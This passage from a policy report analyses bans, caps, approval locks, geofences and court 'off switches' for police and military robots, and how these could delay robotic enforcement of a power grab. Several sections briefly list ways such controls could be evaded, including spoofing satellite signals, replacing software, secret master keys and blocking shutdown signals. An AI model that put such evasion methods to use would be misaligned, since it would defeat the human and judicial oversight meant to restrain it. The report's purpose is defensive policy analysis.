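Police get narrower exceptions. They may use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and they may train for some of these uses. They may not aim it at a person, so the bill would have forbidden what happened in Dallas. It is less clear how a court would rule if police blew up a wall, killed the gunman behind it, and said they had only meant to destroy property.

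The bill also makes it a crime for anyone, including officials, to use a robot to physically restrain a person, whether or not the robot is armed. The exceptions for police do not seem to cover restraint. This may be the most useful clause against robotic enforcement, but it would not clearly apply to a row of heavy robots parked across the doors of a parliament. The Policing Project's framework goes further, recommending that police robots not obstruct a person's movement except in search and rescue or to keep people away from a hazard. A government that wanted to close a parliament could still use the hazard exception by declaring the building unsafe.

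Any individual may sue over a violation, and a judge may award damages or issue an injunction. The winner can recover legal fees, without which few people could afford to sue a police department. If prosecutors answer to the governor's allies, private lawsuits may be the only way to enforce the ban. But a plaintiff needs to know what the police are doing. An earlier version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *House Docket, No. 960* (2025), required police to report every use of a robot. H.5444 requires quarterly reports only for robots that carry a weapon or a disrupter, a tool for disabling bombs. A department could therefore greatly expand its unarmed fleet without reporting anything under the bill.

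H.5444 is written as a permanent ban on armed police robots. It has no expiry date and no condition, such as the adoption of safeguards, that would end the ban. It would amount to a delay only if a later legislature repealed it.

### Whether it passed

The Massachusetts House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, according to House Speaker Ron Mariano's notice *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). It did not become law before formal sessions ended on 31 July. At the end of August, LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed it with the Senate Ways and Means committee, which had received it on 21 May. An earlier version died at the end of 2024.

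The robot ban still had a slim chance of passing. New rules let legislators vote after July on bills that had reached a conference committee, where the two chambers settle their differences, according to NEPM's *Massachusetts lawmakers pivot to campaign trail mode as regularly scheduled sessions end* (2026). The law firm Mintz had suggested in a Mondaq article (2026) that legislators might add the ban to a larger economic development bill. That bill did go to conference, and the Senate's fact sheet on it highlights $25 million for robotics research and new safety duties for large AI developers.

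The House vote may have been nearly unanimous partly because the bill mainly targets private owners of armed robots. Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) reports that Representative Michael Day cited two planned civilian attacks in support of the bill, one on an energy substation and one on a pride parade. Boston Dynamics and a drone industry association also testified in favour of the Senate's version. A ban on privately owned armed robots is popular with manufacturers, who would otherwise have to explain why someone had armed their product.

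Restrictions on police have been harder to enact. California's legislature unanimously passed a similar bill, AB 2681, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Mondaq, he thought it would limit beneficial police uses of robots and departments' ability to use force with them. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reported that a Montana proposal would have applied to everyone, including local police. The New York State bill was aimed at civilians.

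### Limits on buying

California's AB 481 works more like a procurement limit than a ban, because police may use the listed equipment if their local governing body agrees, and many of these bodies do. World Journal, retelling a CalMatters report, says that almost 60 Californian police agencies have drones and that Stockton approved a $3.15 million contract to connect six drones to a network of 120 licence plate cameras. Local votes make this expansion public, but they slow it only where residents object and their representatives listen.

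More residents have begun to object. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) describes routine policy hearings turning into major disputes over surveillance. But police can also bypass the approval system. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, write that the city's police expanded their use of drones beyond their written policy and evaded local and state oversight. The city's supervisors had rejected killer robots less than four years earlier.

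In July 2026, the Minneapolis city council rejected a contract with Skydio, a large American drone maker, for a trial of police drones on a 6–6 tie, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes down drone pilot program for police department* (2026). Police wanted the drones to reach emergencies faster, while opponents objected to surveillance and to Skydio's other customers. Police in neighbouring St. Paul already had such drones, but the city's leaders halted an expansion that September, as *St. Paul Leaders Halt Expansion of Police Drone Program* (2026) reports.

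The Minneapolis trial would have lasted 75 days and cost the city nothing, so a procurement limit that controls only spending would not have stopped it. Such a limit would not stop gifts either, such as the $9.4 million that a cryptocurrency billionaire gave San Francisco's police for drones and surveillance, which World Journal also mentions. To slow robotic enforcement, a limit would have to count the machines a force can use, including those it borrows, leases or receives as gifts.

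A limit on buying police robots would need to define what is being limited, because a cap on staff or spending may do little to limit a police force's reach if one person can supervise several machines. More than 1,000 American police and public safety agencies had federal waivers by February 2026 for drones that fly to emergencies beyond the operator's sight, according to Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*. Beryl Lipton of EFF told Truthout that a person often manages the video feed but increasingly does not fly the drone.

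### A moratorium with a purpose

The Policing Project's framework comes closest to proposing a delay to prepare safeguards. It recommends a moratorium on police robots using force, whether with lethal or less-lethal weapons. Police could not arm a robot for use against people, use one in a way reasonably likely to injure someone, or use one to physically threaten anyone. The framework's reasons are that police oversight is too weak, partly because the law often shields officers from liability, and that researchers know too little about how robots that can use force affect people.

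The framework suggests that the moratorium could last until a task force had studied the matter. The task force would survey the machines on sale and in development, set criteria for safety and accountability, and find out what the public thinks, especially in places where police are most likely to use the robots. It would identify which safeguards must exist before police may use robots to apply force, and propose changes to the law, such as removing immunity for reckless conduct. It would also consider the implications for "long-term safety and existential risk".

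Unlike H.5444 and the New York bills, this gives someone the job of using the extra time. But the moratorium could end when the task force finishes its study, even if no one has adopted the safeguards. Legislators could fix this by requiring the safeguards to be in force before the moratorium ends. They would also have to add questions about command, such as how many people must approve an order to a large fleet.

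EFF favours a lasting prohibition. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, Guariglia (2026) argues that cities should not buy armed drones or robots and should restrict multi-purpose ones from causing harm. The restriction matters more for delay, since a multi-purpose machine can enter service unarmed. He also points out that companies' promises do more than laws to determine whether American police arm drones, and Skydio's chief executive had just retreated from his company's earlier position. Guariglia's *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, published on 30 November 2026, connects police robots to that month's UN talks on autonomous weapons.

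A 2018 federal law prohibits anyone from flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon" unless the head of the Federal Aviation Administration authorises it. Guariglia told the news site 404 Media that he did not see how police could legally arm drones (Gault, 2026, *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*). But the law does not apply to ground robots and may not cover every less-lethal weapon, and the official who can grant exceptions works for the president.

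### What the bans would postpone

| Rule | Machines covered | Police may not | Police may still |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota law, 2015 | Drones | Arm them with lethal weapons | Arm them with less-lethal weapons |
| San Francisco decision, December 2022 | Police robots | Use them to kill | Use unarmed robots |
| New York City proposal, 2021 | Robots | Use armed ones, or use any in a way likely to kill or seriously injure | Patrol and search with unarmed robots |
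| New York City bill, 2026 | Robots other than drones | Use armed ones, or use any in a way likely to injure | Expand drone fleets |
| Massachusetts H.5444, 2026 | Drones and ground robots | Use weapons on people, or restrain people by robot | Use weapons on explosives and some property |
| Policing Project framework | Drones and ground robots | Use or threaten force by robot, or block people's way | Search and watch, under separate rules |

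These rules mostly target weapons and injuries, and none of the bans on force limits how many unarmed robots a police department may own. A department could comply for years while buying a large fleet, training operators, and connecting the robots to one command system. This would create an overhang, because once the ban ended, the department would only have to arm the robots.

How long it takes to arm police robots depends on the weapon. In Dallas, officers armed one robot during a standoff. A government would need suitable weapons, new software and extensive testing to arm several thousand so that they could fire accurately, reload and tell officers from bystanders. That could take months or longer if police had never been allowed to practise. Tear gas dispensers would be much quicker to fit, so a ban on arming robots delays precise lethal force more than it delays crude intimidation.

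The Massachusetts bill would do more than the others because it also covers manufacture and sale. If companies cannot sell armed robots to police or private buyers in a state, they have less reason to design them for that market. The effect would be small if only one state did this. Defence companies could also keep developing armed robots for the military, and a police force could later adopt one of those models.

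A criminal ban such as H.5444 also puts the people who would attach the weapons and install the software at risk of prison. In Seoul, fear of later prosecution may have been one reason soldiers held back. The same fear could make a police technician refuse or stall, so a ban can preserve some of the human check even after the police have acquired the robots. This works only if the technician expects the courts to survive the crisis.

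The exemptions are a more serious problem than the loopholes for police. An American president who attempted what Yoon did would probably turn to the armed forces, federal agents or the National Guard. The Massachusetts bill exempts the armed forces and the National Guard, and a city ban applies to none of the three. State and city rules could still matter if a governor or mayor tried to abuse power, or if a president needed local police to control many cities at once. In the second case, the president would still need willing officers in each city whose police had no robots.

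### How long such bans last

A draft drone manual on the New Orleans police department's website in June 2026 allowed armed drones with written approval from the police superintendent. The version that took effect on 1 July forbids weapons of any kind. The department told Gault that the earlier version was only a draft and that it would not arm drones. In August the city council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on drone flights, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). The department removed the permission to arm drones within weeks, however, and could restore it just as quickly.

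The city's experience with facial recognition is less encouraging. Its council banned police from using the technology in December 2020. About 19 months later, in July 2022, after a rise in violent crime, the council loosened the ban to let police investigate serious offences with it. Police did not follow even the looser rule. Gault recounts that they worked secretly for two years with a private camera network that gave them live facial recognition, until *The Washington Post* exposed this in 2025. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, the department continued to use the network in breach of local law.

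A police robot ban could fail in the same way if a private security company owned the robots and used them to help police. H.5444 guards against this by applying to everyone, while the New York City proposals apply only to the police department.

Virginia's experience was closer to what supporters of delay hope for. From July 2021, the state barred local police from buying or using facial recognition unless the legislature expressly allowed it. A year later, the legislature allowed it for certain purposes but required the software to reach 98% accuracy in federal tests. Legislators had used the year to write at least one safeguard. But rules for refusing an unlawful order are much harder to write than an accuracy standard, and would probably take more than a year.

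These two examples suggest that fear of crime can end a local ban well before the five or ten years that difficult safeguards might need. They cannot show how often such bans fail, because a ban that a council repeals attracts more attention than one that stays in force. Robots would add a temptation to lift the ban that facial recognition lacked, because the police might already own the machines by the time a crime wave arrived.

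## Limits on using military robots at home

Robots that an army buys for a foreign war remain available for use at home after the war ends. In October 2026 the acting secretary of the US Army ordered faster fielding, by fiscal 2028, of autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and breaching machines, which clear obstacles for advancing troops, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The army wants them for fighting other armies, but a machine built to get through minefields could probably also clear a barricade outside a parliament.

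A limit on buying military robots cannot solve this problem unless the country also gives up using them abroad. A limit on domestic deployment has to apply to robots that the government already owns and knows how to use. It reduces military strength only slightly, so Congress might accept it more readily than a ban on buying, but a president could break it in the time it takes to load the robots onto trucks.

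### Soldiers as police

The main American limit is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which makes it a crime to use any part of the army, navy, marines, air force or space force to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorises it. The penalty is up to two years in prison. The Act's wording is not limited to human soldiers, so it presumably covers military robots too.

Prosecutions under the Posse Comitatus Act have been extremely rare, so the Act works mostly by giving officers and their lawyers a reason to refuse orders that would break it. The people who transport a robot and switch it on would have the same reason. Courts can also intervene, though slowly. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had broken the Act by using troops in Los Angeles, but by then nearly three months had passed since the deployment began and most of the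 troops had left.

The largest exception is the Insurrection Act. It lets a president use the armed forces inside the country when a state asks for help against an insurrection, when he considers that unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when a state fails to protect people's constitutional rights. Only the first requires the state's consent, and none requires a vote in Congress. The president must order those involved to disperse before he sends troops, but the Act doesn't limit how long the troops stay. Using robots would leave this legal authority unchanged, but the president would have to persuade fewer people to carry out his orders.

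The National Guard is another gap in the law. Governors normally command Guard units, and while they do, the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to those units, even if the federal government pays. It applies once the president takes command. The Act is especially weak in the District of Columbia, where Congress meets. The District has no governor, so its Guard answers to the president, but the Justice Department has long maintained that the Guard can do police work there without breaking the Act.

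The Act does not cover immigration agents or other civilian federal police, and another law lets the Pentagon lend equipment to civilian law enforcement. If the army lent robots to one of these agencies and the agency's staff ran them, the Act might no longer apply.

### Directive 3000.09

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the current version dates from January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", in the 2012 wording quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must approve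 most such weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that describes weapons acting without further human intervention. "Appropriate levels" of judgment could mean that a person approves each shot, or only that someone approved the mission the day before.

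The directive's purpose also limits its value against a power grab. The directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, aims to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", such as a software fault that makes a weapon fire at the wrong target. That aim doesn't cover a president who deliberately orders machines to fire at a crowd.

The department could rescind the directive at any time, as Forethought points out. Outsiders also know little about how the directive works in practice, because the department has not said much about which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

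On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the purpose as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. That would help against a rogue officer but not against a president, who is at the top of the chain.

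A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hasty revision, asking how the department would reduce them if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026). He was worried about American service members and their allies rather than repression at home. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them.

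The 90 days ended on 3 September. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, called the deadline a chance to build human control into the weapons. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress could make these rules harder to withdraw by putting them into the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would write the directive's review process into law and require that:

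- human operators can supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or stop them
- the weapons have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- the military keeps records of how they selected targets
- an incident repository collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems generally.

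For a legislature worried about its own military, the records are the most useful of these safeguards, provided someone outside the executive can read them. The power to stop a weapon belongs to its commanders and operators, so it helps little if they abuse the weapon themselves. A robot that obeyed an unlawful order without malfunctioning might never appear in the incident repository. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

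The requirements the Arms Control Association describes apply wherever the military uses a weapon, but they would not stop it from using one in Chicago. Section 1005 of the committee's text, U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), is headed "Prohibition on provision of support to Department of Homeland Security". If it covers equipment, it could stop the Pentagon from lending robots to immigration agents. But it appears among sections on budgets and audits, so it may mainly concern money. Another section would bring unmanned systems into the security of military installations. That is a reasonable use, but it would also put more robots on American soil and give soldiers practice in using them there.

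Section 917 would create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line and specialist careers. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a similar body, the Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). According to National Law Review, the president can establish this command without new legislation if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. A single command would make the robots easier to count and audit, but it could also let a ruler control many of them through one general.

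The bill's final text was unsettled in early December 2026. The House committee's version has an AI incident reporting programme and a policy update instead of the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. In November, Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and defence spending to "get resolved at the same time". A few weeks later, Defense Daily reported that Congress had not agreed on spending totals. It also reported that support in the bill for the new command looked "tenuous". Even if the Senate text survives unchanged, its known rules would govern how the military uses autonomous weapons at home but would not clearly limit whether it uses them.

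The previous year's act may also matter because it told the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee. According to the Institute for Law & AI, senior officials will use the committee to set policy on the risks of advanced AI, including AGI. This gives those officials the job of preparing safeguards, but they all work for the executive branch.

### The rival bills

The committee based its text largely on a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Senators Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff and Mark Kelly had each introduced a separate proposal. Kelly worked on his with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

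Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, has no clause on domestic use, but some of its general rules could help. The Pentagon's testing director would have to certify any autonomous weapon that works without human supervision before the Pentagon could field it. The Pentagon would also have to test the weapon again after any significant change in its operational environment. American streets are very different from battlefields, so a determined director could delay a domestic deployment for months. The Pentagon would also have to report regularly to Congress on the autonomous weapons it had fielded or was developing, which would help lawmakers notice an overhang. But most of the design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The bill would protect operators who report unreliable weapons or bad controls, but it offers no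 similar channel for reporting an unlawful order.

Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, is stricter about who is responsible. For every use of an autonomous weapon, the Pentagon would have to name an accountable commander, the highest-ranking officer with authority over it. The weapon would have to stay within a set area, period and group of targets, and stop if it could not. If it lost contact with its operators, it could not choose new targets on its own. These rules would also apply wherever the weapon is. At least one officer could therefore fear prosecution if the weapon fired on a crowd, but a ruler might need to find only one officer without that fear.

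There is less evidence about Slotkin's bill. The Arms Control Association describes the committee's text as less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. Kelly's bill has no surveillance clause, so the comparison is probably mainly with Slotkin's and Schiff's. Limits on surveillance would make it harder for a ruler to find opponents, but would not prevent physical uses of robots, such as blocking a door.

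### Funding bans

A funding ban bars the government from spending money on a particular activity. Because transporting, charging and operating a robot all cost money, a ban can restrict the use of robots the army already owns. Congress could forbid spending on any autonomous coercive system used against people inside the United States, with exceptions for tests and for defence against a foreign attack. Such a ban would also make it illegal to rehearse crowd control with the robots, so units would be less ready to use them if a president later ignored the ban.

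Congress has kept some bans of this kind in force for many years. The Senate text for fiscal 2027 would extend four on the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, including one on moving detainees to the United States. These bans helped keep the camp open throughout Barack Obama's presidency, although he wanted to close it. But in 2014 his administration exchanged five detainees for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the Pentagon had illegally spent money on the exchange, and nobody was prosecuted. A funding ban seems to work well against a project that needs years of contracts and construction, but badly against an action the executive can finish in a day, such as closing a parliament, because auditors would report only afterward.

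A president could also pay from another agency's budget or claim that his constitutional powers override the ban. Officials might argue that a robot carrying only tear gas is not a coercive system, so the definition would need to include restraint and threats.

Most funding bans expire with the budget that contains them, which makes them a form of delay. Each year, Congress could check whether the safeguards were ready before deciding whether to renew the ban. But the ban could also end because Congress missed a deadline or gave it up in a deal on another issue.

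Congress can slow purchases by failing to agree on funding. The Trump administration included $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance programme in a request for money outside the ordinary defence budget, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). By early December that request seemed close to failure. Congress could still find the money elsewhere, but a budget dispute may delay military drones more than any of the bills on autonomous weapons. That delay would not produce any safeguards.

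### Force caps

A force cap limits how many armed autonomous systems an organization may hold, or how much autonomous force one person may command. Congress already sets similar limits for people. The annual defence bill fixes the number of troops in each service, and the Senate text also caps the number of reservists on active duty in operational support. But a president can waive some of these limits during a national emergency. The United States has had at least one declared emergency in force at all times since 1979, so a cap on robots would need to leave out that exception.

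In a hypothetical country, holding one city district requires 400 machines on the street at all times. Each machine spends two-thirds of the day charging or under repair, so the government needs three machines for every one on duty, or 1,200 per district. Holding 50 districts across the country would take 60,000 machines, but the legislature caps the fleet at 3,000.

| Task | Machines needed | Share the capped fleet could supply |
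|---|---|---|
| Hold 50 districts | 60,000 | 5% |
| Hold 50 districts after upgrades make each machine four times as effective | 15,000 | 20% |
| Hold five districts in the capital | 6,000 | 50% |
| Keep 300 machines around parliament day and night | 900 | More than enough |

Under the cap, the ruler would still need people for 95% of the work across the country. That share would fall as the machines improve, so a fixed cap would need regular revision. It would fall much faster if the government converted civilian robots. Adding 50,000 of them, as in the earlier example of an overhang, would give it 53,000 machines, or 88% of what it needed. The cap also would not protect parliament, because closing one building takes so few machines.

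A limit on how many machines each officer may direct would help there. With a limit of 100, the ruler would need nine officers to surround parliament. If each would obey with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the chance that a particular nine all obey is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. The full fleet has 30 such officers, of whom about 24 would obey, so a ruler who could keep asking would probably find nine. But each officer who refused could warn parliament, which might stop the ruler if the machines were still some hours away.

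An AI system that coordinated all 30 units could make these officers irrelevant, so the limit would have to cover software that gives orders to other machines. Forethought notes that general-purpose military AI, which no specific rules govern, could eventually command entire battalions. Officials could evade a cap by counting a swarm of drones as one system, storing weapons separately so that the robots counted as unarmed, or leaving machines with a contractor. Inspectors would need access to warehouses and command software, much of which is secret.

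An army preparing for a major war would want far more than 3,000 machines. A legislature might therefore cap only those based at home and ready to use. The protection would then last only as long as it took to bring the others back from abroad or out of storage.

A cap on the total number of robots delays robotic enforcement until the legislature raises the cap or the robots improve enough that the permitted number can do the job. A cap on how many robots each commander controls could be a lasting safeguard, since it keeps several people involved however good the robots become.

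### Approval by several people

Designers could also lock a robot's weapons, or its ability to operate at home, until several people gave permission. The software might require three valid digital signatures out of five before it accepted an order. This would prevent one corrupt official from starting an unlawful mission, while still allowing a lawful mission to go ahead if one official were missing or dead.

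Schiff's bill has a similar-sounding rule, but it covers the approval of a type of weapon. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to verify together that a weapon's design met the requirements before formal development began, which is close to the review the directive already requires. Once they had approved the design, they would have no further say in whether a president sent a thousand of the weapons to Chicago.

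Who must approve the use of military robots at home matters more than how many people must approve it. American nuclear forces require two people to carry out a launch so that no lone officer can start a war, but the president can order the launch alone. Requiring three signatures would add little if all three officials owed their jobs to the person giving the order. Judges would be harder to replace, and they already do something similar when they decide whether police may search a house. Courts might strike down a veto for congressional leaders, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overrule executive decisions without passing a law.

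A president could evade the rule by dismissing officials who refused to sign and naming acting replacements. Section 507 of the Senate text would require the Pentagon to notify Congress when it removes certain generals and admirals, which might give some warning. The rule could also be evaded if signers gave blanket approval in advance, or if the office that maintains the locks secretly kept a master key.

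Requiring several people to approve any use of military robots at home is a lasting safeguard, and the military could adopt it with its first robots. The requirement would delay deployment only if the law also banned domestic deployment until testers had shown that the locks against unapproved use worked. Waiting for approval would do much less harm at home than in a war, because police and soldiers could still respond to an emergency in the meantime.

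### Geographic limits

Geofencing software compares a machine's position with a stored map. A weapon sent to a foreign battlefield could carry a map that excluded the United States. Schiff's bill would require limits on location, time and targets, and would bar the system from expanding them "without explicit human authorization".

The authorisation is the weak point, because under that bill the accountable commander could approve a larger area. A general who supported a coup could therefore add Washington to the map. It would be safer if the software also required a court's signature before accepting any map that included American territory. Someone could also get around the limit by broadcasting false satellite signals, so that a robot miscalculated its position, or by replacing its software.

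Software limits can disappear across a whole fleet at once. In January 2025 the Chinese drone maker DJI stopped blocking its drones from flying in restricted American airspace and gave pilots warnings instead. If the map of restricted areas is stored in a tamper-resistant chip, technicians have to change each machine by hand. Changing 10,000 robots at two hours each would take 200 technicians 100 hours, or more than a week of long shifts, and some of them might refuse. Even a short delay could give a legislature time to act, since the South Korean parliament needed less than three hours to vote down martial law.

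The military cannot bar its robots from the whole country, because it has to train with them and might need them against an invasion or a drone attack. The map would need exceptions for training grounds and bases, some of which are close to large cities. Manufacturers could hold the keys to the map, but according to Small Wars Journal's summary, Trump's June memorandum requires contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval.

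A geographic limit is mainly a lasting safeguard. It leaves the robots fully usable abroad, and its main effect at home is to make an instant decision take days and involve more people.

### Answering to courts

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including by law enforcement. His January essay had asked only for great caution and oversight. The ban would still let American forces use these weapons in war, which is the subject of the UN talks in Geneva. Amodei has a stake in the debate because his company, Anthropic, has been in conflict with the Pentagon, but the ban would cover many weapons that Anthropic does not make.

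Like the Massachusetts bill, his ban would be permanent unless a later legislature lifted it. It applies to "fully autonomous" machines, so a government could try to avoid it by having one person at a screen approve targets for 500 machines and claiming that a human was in control. To preserve the human check, a ban would have to limit how many machines one person may supervise.

Amodei wants accountability rules for the weapons that remain legal, especially the systems that coordinate other weapons. The rules would require these machines to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers "rather than blindly following orders". He suggests giving a legal review panel or the courts an "off switch", training the systems to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight, or both.

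Unlike the Senate committee's rules, an off switch gives someone outside the chain of command the power to stop the robots. But a judge has to learn of the deployment, hear the case and act before the robots finish their task. The ruling on troops in Los Angeles took nearly three months, and a court holding the switch would need a judge on duty day and night. The ruler might also block the shutdown signal. Engineers could solve this by making robots inside the country shut down unless a court renewed their permission every few hours, so that blocking the court's signal would disable them. The same design would be dangerous for robots abroad, because an enemy could disable an army by jamming the signal.

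Training a system to respond to legitimate authority would avoid the problem of a blocked signal, but the system could face the same dispute as Yoon's guards over who held that authority. The Pentagon might also train its weapons to put the chain of command first. If a revised directive emphasised respect for the chain of command, a robot might follow the president's instructions despite a court order against them.

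## Export restrictions and bans on foreign robots

An export restriction bans the sale of robots, their parts or their chips to foreign buyers, or requires a licence for it. It delays governments that buy their robots abroad, but not those that can buy from domestic manufacturers. If the United States stopped exporting police robots, American police could still buy as many as before, and manufacturers that had lost their foreign customers would be keen to sell to them.

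A ban on importing foreign robots, or on buying them with public money, slows the growth of a country's police and military fleets by raising the price of robots, so that a fixed budget buys fewer. Boston Dynamics put its Spot robot dog on sale in 2020 for about $75,000, while the Chinese company Unitree launched a smaller and less capable robot dog in 2023 for about $1,600. The slowdown may not last, because domestic manufacturers protected from foreign competition can expand, and the government may end up with a supply that no foreign country can cut off.

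Legislators who restrict robot exports or ban foreign robots are usually worried about missiles, stolen data or foreign competition. They rarely act to preserve the check that human soldiers and police place on a ruler.

### Two international agreements

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal political understanding among 35 mostly Western states, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's course on uncrewed military systems. It was set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. It covers drones because they can deliver warheads too. Members promise a "strong presumption of denial" for exports of any system that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, and have more freedom to sell smaller ones. The MTCR does not cover robots that walk or drive.

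A ruler doesn't need a 500 kg payload to frighten a crowd. Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, the most widely sold armed drone of recent years, carries about 150 kg. The agreement is also weak above the line. The Akinci, a larger drone from the TB2's manufacturer, Baykar, carries about 1,500 kg. Turkey is a member of the MTCR, yet the country list in Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) includes Azerbaijan, Mali and Pakistan among those that have received it. (MALE stands for medium altitude, long endurance.)

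The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, has 42 members, including Turkey and Russia but not China. Members agree on two lists, one of weapons and one of civilian goods with military uses, and put the listed items under national export controls, but each member decides what to sell. The lists include military drones, some civilian drones, robots specially designed for military use, and robots for a few extreme settings, such as places with high radiation. A humanoid designed for warehouses would probably not be on either list, even if the buyer were a foreign riot police force.

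### American rules since 2020

In July 2020 the first Trump administration began treating large drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as if they were below the MTCR's 500 kg line. This removed the strong presumption that their export would be denied, and the Biden administration kept the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, the large armed drones that the United States used over Afghanistan.

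The Commerce Department loosened its export rules for small drones on 13 August 2026. The old rules had covered most commercial drones designed to fly beyond the operator's sight, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). Companies can now export such drones to most countries without a licence if the drones have a range below 300 km, don't carry certain sensitive cameras, lasers or navigation equipment, and fly for less than three hours, which is still long enough to follow most protest marches from start to finish.

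The new rule keeps a licence requirement for military users in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. American export law counts national police in those countries as military users, so this is one of the few provisions that could slow the growth of a foreign police robot fleet. The United States also requires licences, partly on human rights grounds, to export handcuffs, riot-control water cannon and similar police equipment to many more countries. Adding robots that can restrain people or spray tear gas to that equipment list would need no new treaty, and it would serve the aim of delay much better than a limit on payload or range.

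Trump announced tariffs on certain imported drones and their parts on the same day as the August rule. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) describes both steps as support for the American drone industry. The tariffs may slow American police purchases for a while, but together the two steps are meant to produce more American drones and sell them to more governments.

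### What China restricts and what it sells

China has required export licences since September 2023 for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, radars and radio equipment. It also forbids companies to export any civilian drone they know is for military use. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the American company whose police drones Minneapolis later rejected, because Skydio had sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supplier and for several months supplied only one battery with each drone. The sanctions therefore slowed American police drones, although China did not impose them to protect Americans from their own government.

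Chinese export controls can also affect ground robots. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export some rare-earth magnets, which robots use in their joint motors. Elon Musk said that month that the requirement was affecting Tesla's humanoid robot, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used in weapons.

China is much less restrictive about police technology. In a 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment, Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies in 63 countries and from American companies in 32. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import such technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. If governments buy robots the same way, orders will peak when rulers most fear their own people. Small Wars Journal reports that China attaches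 no human rights conditions to its drone sales in Africa, so it seems unlikely to refuse police robots to a friendly government over concerns about repression.

### The American Security Robotics Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer introduced the American Security Robotics Act on 26 March 2026, and Representative Elise Stefanik introduced a House version a week later. The bill aims to protect Americans from national security threats posed by foreign-controlled robots, according to *Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans’ Data from Foreign Adversaries* (2026), from Cotton's office. It would limit procurement based on where a robot comes from, not what it can do.

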